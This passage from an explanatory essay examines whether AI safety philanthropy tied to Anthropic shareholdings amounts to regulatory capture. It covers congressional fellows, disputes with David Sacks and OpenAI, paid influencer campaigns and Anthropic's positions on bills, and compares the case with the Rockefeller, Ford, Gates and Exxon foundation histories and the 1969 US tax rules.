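The fear that Hendrycks describes would be easier to study. A researcher the groups trusted could survey them anonymously about whether they agreed with the MisAnthropic statement, whether they signed it, and what discouraged them from signing. If Coefficient Giving's grantees mentioned their funder far more often than access, neutrality or disagreement, his explanation would look much stronger. Grant records will provide some evidence on whether the fear is justified. Over the next few years, anyone can check whether Coefficient Giving renews grants to organisations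 whose leaders signed as often as grants to similar organisations whose leaders didn't.

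## The charge that safety philanthropy serves Anthropic in politics

In the September 2026 post attacking METR, Bass also accused Anthropic of building "a regulatory capture machine" out of the groups that safety donors fund. Critics had made versions of this charge since 2023.

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve a regulated company instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because rules can keep new competitors out. A company can gain from rules that are too weak to constrain it, or so demanding that only a large company can afford to follow them. Anthropic's critics mostly accuse it of seeking demanding rules.

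For safety philanthropy to be part of this, three things would have to be true:

1. The funder gains if Anthropic gains.
2. The funder pays for policy work.
3. That work leads to rules that favour Anthropic over its rivals.

The first is true of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, at least through the charitable vehicle that holds their Anthropic shares. The second is true of Coefficient Giving, which has funded think tanks, advocates and fellowships. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

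All three can hold without anyone being insincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. Safety groups might be the Baptists here and Anthropic the bootlegger. But the Baptists would have campaigned for the law without any bootleggers, and safety groups may want the same rules whoever owns Anthropic's shares. A critic who attributes the groups' positions to the shares has to show that the groups or their funder would otherwise have wanted different rules.

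### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring AI developers to have a licence. His fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to fund such staff.

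The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, a conservative magazine that retold the story, he explained that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they had a legal entity that could pay the fellows. He denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. That may all be correct, but Horizon still has reason to care what Open Philanthropy thinks, because it owes its start to Open Philanthropy's money.

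Politico cited critics with two different complaints. Some feared that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies right away. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared a strict licensing system that only a few companies could cope with. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. Either outcome could have helped Anthropic, but the first complaint is about too little regulation and the second is about too much, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

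The reporting showed where the fellows sat and who paid for them, and voters had good reason to want to know this. It did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to help Anthropic, and Congress passed no licensing law during that term. The example of the former OpenAI employee also fits poorly with the claim that the programme served Anthropic, because OpenAI was Anthropic's biggest rival.

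A second Politico report, that December, said that staff at RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, was then still an Anthropic trustee, and he should not have held both positions while RAND was helping to write rules for the company. But the reporting requirement applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI or Google, and start-ups training smaller models were exempt.

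### David Sacks and the cost of compliance

The best-known version of the charge is about Anthropic itself. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups.

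Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the attack to nonprofits. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to regulate the whole country through California.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) responded more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The California law at issue, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which Anthropic supported and had proposed in an early form. Amodei added that hurting start-ups would make no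 sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument is weaker than the one based on the exemption, because a company can sell to thousands of start-ups and still want to hold back the few that build competing models.

Reid Hoffman, an investor who helped cover OpenAI's expenses in 2017, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He has said that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic.

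Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and called the regulator he thought Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, explains the theory that Anthropic would use fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and freely available models. Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules.

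To illustrate the effect of an exemption, suppose following a law costs any company a hypothetical $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in August, which was about $65 billion.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with SB 53's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | nothing |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

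The exemption removes the burden that could force a start-up to close. A company with $1 billion in revenue still bears a heavier cost relative to its size than Anthropic does, but 1% is unlikely to drive it out of business. Sacks's argument would be much stronger against a rule that every developer must get a licence before releasing anything, because waiting for approval can hurt a small company more than the fee does.

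### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was behind some of the nonprofits it subpoenaed during his lawsuit. Four days before Sacks's first post, Encode's Nathan Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with one of the subpoenas. He said OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI made a similarly broad demand for records of whom he had talked to about the company.

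Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode. Calvin and Johnston both said Musk didn't fund them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly said the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Kwon had a point about the money, since a court would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for opposition to his rival's restructuring. Messages to legislators about a safety bill are much harder to connect to the lawsuit. A small nonprofit also has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, so asking about funding can itself put pressure on a critic. OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk controlled either group, and neither group was a dependable ally of Anthropic, which Calvin and Johnston both later criticised harshly.

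### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

The argument reached a much bigger audience on 8 September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI for a total of three years and said neither company was developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

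Bass offered a different explanation six days later. In his account, rising Anthropic shares give safety funders more money, which they spend on evaluators such as METR and on frightening news coverage. The coverage makes Anthropic's models look powerful and new regulation look necessary. The company then grows, and the cycle starts again. Bass presented Coxon as a product of this cycle.

For the news coverage, Bass named the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI and publishes Transformer. Tarbell's policy bars corporate gifts from companies directly involved in building frontier AI. When Transformer described the policy in March, it also barred personal gifts from those companies' employees. Like METR's rules, the policy doesn't cover gifts from a foundation that owns shares in such companies, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. So Bass is right that some of the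 same money pays for both policy work and reporting on AI.

His cycle also depends on alarm about AI being good for Anthropic, which is doubtful. Alarm may impress investors, but it can also lead to lawsuits, delays and laws that cost the company money. Coxon's resignation led lawmakers to call for regulation and several AI executives to endorse slowing development. A funder that cared only about its Anthropic shares would be taking a considerable risk by paying for more alarm.

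A week after Bass's post, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety groups to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation. It objected, mostly on political grounds, to the views of METR's chief executive on open borders and to METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government. RAND's federal funding has no bearing on whether anyone is serving Anthropic. The foundation's better point is that a law requiring AI companies to admit outside evaluators would give those evaluators power, whoever pays them.

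### Who pays the accusers

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) investigated the people making these accusations. Johnston used keyword searches, with help from AI tools, to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and picked out dozens of accounts that had promoted the backlash. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. The number of posts making each attack jumped right after Coxon resigned.

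Many of the most active accounts belonged to people tied to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two industry-linked advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see safety fears as industry hype.

This is good evidence about who amplified the charge but weaker evidence of coordination. People interested in AI were arguing about the same resignation that week, so a sudden jump could be expected without a plan. Johnston also chose accounts because they had joined in, so his sample can't show what fraction of all critics had industry ties. He runs The Midas Project, which published the analysis in its publication Model Republic, so he is on one side of the dispute. He acknowledges that safety groups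 are well funded too, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

A later investigation found signs of payment. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November, reported that links in posts by more than 80 influencers passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for clicks. At least two dozen of the campaigns concerned AI. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and only three promoted articles cautious about AI. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Other posts had links to Innovation Council Action, which has ties to Sacks. The tracking addresses are fairly convincing evidence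 that Urban Legend was involved, but they don't show which client paid for most of the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The best figures are for Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, and it and its affiliates had a little over $20 million left. Together, these are less than half of the launch figure, probably because donors didn't pay everything they had promised. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

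These donors have obvious reasons to accuse Anthropic. Brockman helps run its main rival, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that might have to follow new rules. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose funding is tied to the other side, but anyone can check the spending in official filings.

### Why the accusers' motives don't settle it

An accuser's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. Sacks could have a financial motive to attack Anthropic and still be right about a bill. Likewise, safety groups' arguments about dangerous AI aren't wrong just because a donor owns shares in an AI company.

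Motive matters most when listeners have to take someone's word. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had boasted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Nobody else can check a private remark that Baker heard second-hand, so it makes sense to ask what he might gain by repeating it. Motive matters less for a claim that SB 53 crushes start-ups, because anyone can read the law and find the exemption.

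### Company money and foundation money

Transformer reports that Anthropic itself has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC backing the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Such political donations come from different people than foundation grants do, and US law treats the two differently, though critics often add them together.

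| Whose money | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action | Lobbying, and independent groups that back candidates |
| Anthropic's employees | $401,250 to campaigns for four candidates, by March 2026 | Candidates, within legal limits, and political groups |
| Foundation grants to charities | Open Philanthropy's $2.9 million for Horizon | Research, training and some advocacy, but no candidates |

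A company that funds politicians who support the laws it prefers is doing ordinary political spending, and the public should judge it as such. Anthropic's $20 million is direct evidence that the company wants to influence AI law, but not that Coefficient Giving helps it do so.

Neither side has reliably gotten the results it wanted from its spending. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman whom Public First Action supported, and he lost his race for Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Other safety groups have joined in, such as Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending shortly before the November elections.

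### What happened on actual bills

The third condition is best tested by comparing what funded groups wanted with what Anthropic wanted, and asking who would have had to obey.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is the clearest case of a funded group asking for more than Anthropic would accept. Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe, and would have let the state sue them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, co-sponsored it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was "not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*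 (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic was friendlier to SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill. Publishing safety protocols, as the law requires, took Anthropic little extra effort because it already did so. Its main American rivals had published similar documents too, so the law gave Anthropic no great advantage over them, which weakens the argument that it was forcing rivals to copy its habits. Anthropic also opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which would have freed it and every other company from SB 53. The Senate removed the ban from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1.

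The dispute over Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which leaked in autumn 2026, reversed the usual accusation. Calvin complained that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block the development or release of an AI system. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing no law, given how much state law it would have replaced.

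Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He defended the company's wider record by listing policies that had cost it money, and said it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. Mowshowitz agrees that the policies cost Anthropic money but thinks it had little choice in several cases.

If the draft was an attempt at regulatory capture, it aimed to weaken rules. It would have helped OpenAI and Google too, so it doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants to crush competitors. Encode's opposition counts against the charge only to the extent that Encode depends on donors with Anthropic shares. The Center for AI Safety is better evidence because its funding from Open Philanthropy is public.

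| Measure | Anthropic's position | Who would feel the effect | Advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Wanted it weaker, then cautiously supported it | Developers of the most expensive models, including Anthropic | Little |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | All AI companies, which would have had fewer rules | None from opposing it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Supported | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Small |
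| Leaked federal draft (2026) | Its own proposal | All frontier companies | None over OpenAI or Google |
| Controls on chip exports to China | Supports | Chinese developers and American chip sellers | Over Chinese rivals |
| Limits on open-weight models | Opposes a ban, favours some rules | Companies that release such models | Possibly large |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the third condition. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting these models. OpenAI and Google signed after some hesitation, but Anthropic did not. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argued that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models"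 while dealing with their particular risks.

Some funded groups have held similar views for years. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, argued in a paper that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. Many groups with the same funder also support limits on chip exports. Both policies would make it harder for Chinese companies, which produce the best open-weight models, to compete with Anthropic.

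There are also safety arguments for export controls and for limits on open-weight models that don't depend on who owns Anthropic. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and a government worried about China's military has reason to restrict chips. Export controls help OpenAI and Google at least as much as Anthropic, and Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Limits on open weights benefit Anthropic more specifically, and there the funders' shares are a better reason for suspicion. The charge would be much more convincing if Coefficient Giving's grantees supported limits that would hurt open-weight developers but opposed equally well-justified limits on closed models. On SB 1047, at least, the Center for AI Safety pushed for strict limits on both kinds of model.

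## Earlier foundations tied to industries they sought to change

For more than a century, Americans have suspected foundations of serving the companies their money came from. The Rockefeller Foundation faced this accusation within two years of its founding in 1913, because it began studying labour relations while the Rockefellers were fighting a strike at a coal company they controlled.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and the Colorado miners

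John D. Rockefeller owned about 41% of the common stock of the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. In 1913, about 9,000 coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike against the company and smaller ones. The following April, a battle at the strikers' camp in Ludlow killed women and children. *The Employee Representation Plan*, from a history site about the company, puts the deaths at 17.

That summer, John D. Rockefeller Jr. planned a large foundation study of how employers and workers could get along. He was the foundation's president and represented his father's interests in the coal company. He chose Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister and future prime minister, to lead the study.

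West (1915), an investigator for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations, printed letters between Rockefeller and King in *Report on the Colorado Strike*. On 1 August 1914, before King had started at the foundation, Rockefeller asked him to outline an organisation for the company's mining camps. It would give miners a way to raise grievances and "any other advantages which may be derived from membership in the union". King suggested boards where managers would meet representatives chosen by the workers, with appeals going as high as the company's directors. He also predicted that the war in Europe would eventually cause unemployment, and that unions would then care less about getting employers to recognise them.

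Rockefeller sent the outline to the company's president, who thought adopting it during the strike would look like an admission of fault. Rockefeller agreed to wait. The strike ended in December without recognition for the union, and the company then invited its miners to elect one representative for every 250 employees.

King's two roles conflicted. The foundation needed him to report honestly on what workers wanted, which might have been an independent union. But Rockefeller, who had hired him, was using King's plan to avoid one. King visited Colorado for the foundation in early 1915 and refused to tell the commission what he had found there. King and a former chairman of the coal company accompanied Rockefeller when the commission's chairman, Frank Walsh, questioned him that May, according to the New York Times' *Rockefeller Says He Tries to Be Fair* (1915).

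West concluded that the company's plan worked only through "its tendency to deceive the public and lull criticism". Basil Manly, the commission's research director, thought the foundation's study was just as compromised. He cited the letter inviting King, which said that Rockefeller and a colleague wanted King's help in their "purely corporate capacity as owners and directors of large industries". Manly also argued that a foundation with its money in big corporations would inevitably adjust its policies to suit them.

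Manly had better evidence that grantees adjust to their funders. Several colleges had given up their religious affiliations to qualify for money from Andrew Carnegie's foundations. He reasoned that a college willing to do that would give up other things even more easily.

He proposed requiring large foundations with broad purposes to get a federal charter, which would limit their size, stop them from spending more than 10% of their principal in a year, and open their investments to inspection. The Commission on Industrial Relations (1916) published his report alongside separate statements by its members. According to the encyclopedia article *Commission on Industrial Relations*, only Walsh and three other commissioners signed the report. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

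Congress had already missed an easier chance to control the Rockefeller Foundation. According to *Democracy & Philanthropy*, the foundation's own history, the family had asked for a federal charter and accepted limits in return, including letting leading federal officials veto new trustees. The House passed the bill in January 1913 by 152 votes to 65, but the Senate ran out of time. New York State then gave the foundation a charter with none of those limits.

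The company's scheme for electing representatives spread to hundreds of other workplaces. The Helena Independent reported that the Russell Sage Foundation, whose money came from a separate fortune, began studying the scheme in 1919 and judged it only a partial success. The Rockefeller Foundation backed away from labour relations after the scandal and turned to public health and medical education. This mostly resolved its conflict of interest, but it also meant that one of the country's richest foundations stopped working on a subject that badly needed study.

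### A gift that Congress refused

Between 1906 and 1914, another Rockefeller charity, the General Education Board, spent $925,750 on agents who taught Southern farmers better methods, partly to help them fight an insect that was destroying their cotton. The Department of Agriculture appointed and supervised the agents. Similarly, the Horizon Institute chose the AI fellows in Congress, according to Open Philanthropy.

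In 1914, members of Congress learned of the agreement between the board and the department, which had never been secret but had not been published. Some of them accused the Rockefellers of undue influence, although the Rockefeller Foundation's history gives no example of bad advice to a farmer. Congress took over the programme and barred the board from taking part. Taxpayers replaced the Rockefeller money, so the farm agents kept working, and their successors still do.

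### Ford, Johnson & Johnson and the rules of 1969

From the 1930s, many business owners gave shares to their foundations to keep control of their companies. *Control Stock* (Abrahamson, 2020) describes how Henry Ford did this. The tax on the largest estates had reached 70%, and Ford worried that his heirs would have to sell the Ford Motor Company to pay it. His lawyer set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 and drafted wills leaving it 95% of the company's shares, all of them non-voting. The family kept the other 5%, which carried all the votes, and saved an estimated $321 million in tax. Until Ford died in 1947, the foundation gave away only about $1 million a year.

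The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is a closer match for an AI safety funder with Anthropic shares. It funds work on health care and health policy, and its fortune came from Johnson & Johnson, which makes drugs and medical supplies, so changes in health policy could affect the value of its shares. Abrahamson lists it among the foundations that rushed to sell shares after Congress changed the law in 1969. He doesn't mention any grant that favoured the company, and the law didn't require evidence of one. Congress judged the foundations by what they owned, just as the Institute of Medicine later defined a conflict of interest by a person's situation.

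*Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road* (Byrnes, 2004) traces a series of hostile inquiries from the Walsh Commission to the 1969 law. The most important critic was Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who spent most of the 1960s investigating foundations' finances. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he pushed the Treasury into doing its own study.

The Treasury Department (1965) surveyed about 1,300 foundations and found that most behaved properly. About 180 held at least a tenth of some class of a company's stock, and in 121 of those cases the donors or other insiders also had a large interest in the company. One foundation had put nearly everything it owned into a company whose common stock was half owned by the foundation's managers. The company's prospects were poor from the start, but the foundation kept its shares, which never paid a dividend and were almost worthless by 1962.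 Treasury officials thought it unrealistic to expect people in that position to judge as an independent person would.

President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969. Three of its rules for private foundations deal with ties to business.

Self-dealing rules bar a foundation from buying from, selling to, renting from or lending to its main donors, its managers, their close relatives or companies they control. With a few exceptions, such as reasonable pay for necessary work, the ban applies even when the terms are fair. An earlier law allowed fair deals, but the government found it too hard to prove in court that a deal was unfair.

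**Business holdings.** The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* generally lets a foundation own up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever the foundation's insiders, including its donor, own. The combined limit rises to 35% if outsiders control the company, and a foundation may always keep a stake of no more than 2% of both the votes and the total value. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift has five years, or sometimes ten, to sell the excess. After that it owes a tax of 10% of the excess, and then 200% if it still doesn't sell.

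**Jeopardising investments.** The law also taxes a foundation that invests in a way that would "jeopardize the carrying out of any of its exempt purposes". In practice, this is a rule against reckless investing that could leave a foundation without enough money for its work. It does not stop a health charity from owning tobacco shares, although the wording sounds as if it would.

Foundations warned that the limit on business holdings would discourage new donors, since shares that kept a donor in control had made up an estimated 40% of all gifts to foundations. The number of new foundations fell at first but rose sharply from the late 1980s. This suggests that people with a lot of money to give away will accept some restrictions, but it doesn't prove that the rule was harmless, because Abrahamson thinks the main reason for the rise was the growth of large fortunes.

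### The Gates Foundation's investments

The 1969 rules allow a foundation to own small stakes in hundreds of companies whose business works against its aims. In January 2007, the *Los Angeles Times* searched the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's investments for such companies.

*Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007) begins with a 14-month-old boy in Ebocha, Nigeria, who had received polio and measles vaccines through a campaign the foundation supported. He also had trouble breathing, which neighbours blamed on smoke from gas flares at a nearby oil plant. The foundation owned shares in Shell, Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Total and Eni, all responsible for flares in the region, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Investments Often Don't Jibe With Philanthropic Priorities* (2007).

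The reporters compared the foundation's holdings with tests of social responsibility and with its own charitable goals. They counted at least $8.7 billion in companies that did not meet these standards, which Net Impact Finland's *Los Angeles Times Uncovers Gates Foundation's Unethical Investments; Foundation Starts Adjusting Portfolio* (2007) gives as 41% of its assets. That percentage excludes government bonds, and the share of the whole $35 billion endowment would be about 25%. The total included nearly $1.5 billion in drug companies that critics accused of keeping medicines from poor countries. The second article, *Money clashes with mission* (Piller, 2007), added mortgage lenders that had treated borrowers badly.

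These totals show how widespread the problem was, but not how much harm the foundation did. The method counts a whole holding if the company fails a test, even if only a small part of its business is responsible. If the foundation had sold its Shell shares, someone else would have owned them and the gas would have kept burning.

The Gates Foundation changed its answer within days. Its chief operating officer, Cheryl Scott, said it was rethinking its investment policy, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Gates Foundation may shift billions into ethical stocks* (2007). But the foundation's *Our Investments* (2007), a statement dated 11 January, said it did not "anticipate any change in our approach to investments". Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, told the newspaper it was "naive" to think that shareholders could change what companies do. Her view is a fair reason to expect little from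 selling shares, but it also weakens the argument for holding them to influence a company.

The newspaper's complaint was that some of the money was undoing the foundation's work. Most of these investments didn't really create a conflict of interest, because no single oil company mattered enough to the endowment to affect a decision about vaccines. The drug companies are closer to the AI case, because a foundation with great influence over global health could affect policies on patents and prices. Even so, $1.5 billion spread across several drug companies was only about 4% of the endowment. If Good Ventures Foundation holds the Anthropic stake that Bass describes, almost half of its assets depend on one company.

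### The Rockefeller Family Fund and Exxon

The Rockefeller Family Fund, a smaller charity than the Rockefeller Foundation, paid for reporting that hurt Exxon Mobil. The company is the largest successor to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, the source of the fund's wealth.

Members of the Rockefeller family first tried to change Exxon quietly as large shareholders, according to an interview on the radio station WVXU (2016). They also filed shareholder resolutions, according to WNYC's *The Family that Made Exxon Is Now a Thorn in Its Side*. Despite their money, famous name and historic connection to the company, they didn't get what they wanted. This is a bad sign for AI safety donors who hope to influence Anthropic with a small shareholding, although those donors may know its founders far better than the Rockefellers knew Exxon's managers.

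The fund also gave money to InsideClimate News and Columbia University's journalism school. In 2015, both published investigations of what Exxon had known about climate change and what it had told the public. New York's attorney general then began investigating the company. In March 2016 the fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments. Exxon replied that the fund had paid for "inaccurate and deliberately misleading stories", Fortune (2016) reported. Lee Wasserman, the fund's director, answered that the fund had supported journalism about the whole industry and had not targeted any particular company.

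By then, however, the fund had hosted a private meeting of activists in Manhattan. One aim listed in an internal document was "to establish in the public's mind that Exxon is a corrupt institution". The meeting made Wasserman's answer harder to believe, though it doesn't show that the journalists had followed instructions, because it took place after the stories came out. The fund would have been wiser to keep its journalism grants separate from its campaigning.

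The reporters quoted Exxon's own research from as early as 1977, so readers didn't have to trust the fund. The legal case was weaker, and in 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that Exxon had misled investors. People could examine the evidence behind both the reporting and the ruling, but much of the evidence behind METR's review of Anthropic is secret, so readers have more reason to care who pays METR.

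David Kaiser, the fund's president and a Rockefeller, acknowledged the irony of "turning against the company where most of the Rockefeller family's wealth was created", according to FA Magazine. The fund paid for the reporting even though its shares gave it a reason to leave Exxon alone, which makes it much easier to believe that its concern about the climate was sincere. A grant that helps Anthropic isn't the same evidence of sincerity when the donor owns Anthropic shares.

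### What the 1969 rules would do about Anthropic shares

Suppose a donor gives a private foundation 3% of Anthropic and keeps another 1%. At the early December share price, the foundation's stake is worth about $60 billion. The table compares the foundation's position with those of a donor-advised fund and a fund owned by Anthropic.

| Holder | Self-dealing | Limit on business holdings | Jeopardising investments |
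|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation with 3% | Can't trade with the donor, but usually can with Anthropic | Well below its 19% limit | Rule doesn't cover shares received as a gift |
| Donor-advised fund | Different rules prevent benefits to the donor | Same limit as a private foundation | Rule doesn't apply |
| Fund owned by Anthropic | Rule doesn't apply | Rule doesn't apply | Rule doesn't apply |

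The foundation could legally keep all of its Anthropic shares, even if it owned nothing else, because the limit on business holdings depends on how much of the company it owns. Congress set the limit to stop families from controlling companies through charities, and a 3% stake isn't enough to control Anthropic.

The self-dealing ban covers deals with insiders, so it doesn't restrict ordinary grants that might affect the share price. The foundation could fund an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, or refuse a grant to one of the company's critics, without breaking this rule. Treasury officials knew in 1965 that bans on particular deals couldn't address "the subtle and continuing conflicts of interest" of donors who control both a foundation and a company.

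The limit on business holdings could matter if Anthropic's seven co-founders put their pledged shares into one foundation. Tax regulations measure voting stock mainly by the power to elect directors. The founders' company has 50.1% of the vote on three of the seven board seats, which gives it

50.1% × 3/7 = 21.5%

of the power to elect the board. Their holdings would already exceed 20%, so the foundation might have to cut its stake to 2% of Anthropic within five or ten years. It could ask for the 35% limit instead, by arguing that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls the company. The founders could also avoid the problem by setting up seven separate foundations. Each would get only about 1% of Anthropic, and the law always allows that much.

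Donor-advised funds have less to worry about. Dario Amodei's accounts, for example, are far below the limit.

None of the three rules applies to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund because it is a company that Anthropic owns. If Anthropic moved the shares to an independent private foundation, Anthropic would become the foundation's main donor and the self-dealing ban would apply. The foundation couldn't pay Anthropic to use Claude, for example, though it could accept free use. It would also have to give away roughly 5% of its assets each year, which might matter more to charities than any of the other rules.

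### Which remedies worked

Selling the shares was the most reliable remedy. It ended the Rockefeller Family Fund's financial interest in Exxon, but it didn't end the accusations, because Exxon's complaint was that the fund was too hostile. After 1969 the law required some foundations to sell, which let them do so without criticising the company. Foundations could also swap shares. In 1972 the Kresge Foundation offered the Ford Foundation 175,000 shares of its founder's retail company in exchange for Ford Motor stock. Congress could pass a rule like the 1969 one for foundations that depend too heavily on one company and give them a few years to comply.

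Separating the investors from the grantmakers has a weaker record. In 2006, Bill and Melinda Gates moved their foundation's endowment into a separate trust and left the foundation to make the grants, but they controlled both. The Ford Foundation held nonvoting shares, so it couldn't run the car company, but the Ford family controlled the company and had appointed the foundation's trustees. Separate boards would help more if different people chose them and the grantmakers didn't know, or didn't care, how the shares were doing. That is hard to arrange when a fall in the share price means fewer grants.

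Refusing the gift worked for the farm agents because Congress could pay them itself. Few AI safety groups have another source of money that large. A group that turns down money from Anthropic shareholders may just have less, and if the most careful groups all refuse it, the groups that stay well funded will be those that worry least about conflicts of interest. Government money could help, as it does for METR, but an evaluator that depends on the government may find it harder to criticise the government's own use of AI.

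A simpler remedy for conflicts like King's is to keep a foundation's researchers from advising the company they study. Rockefeller could have hired one person for the coal company and another for the foundation. AI safety funders can also separate the roles without selling any investments. Holden Karnofsky may still have been on Open Philanthropy's board while he was advising Anthropic on its safety policy. If so, an organisation applying this remedy would have asked him to choose between the two roles.

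### Where the comparison with AI fails

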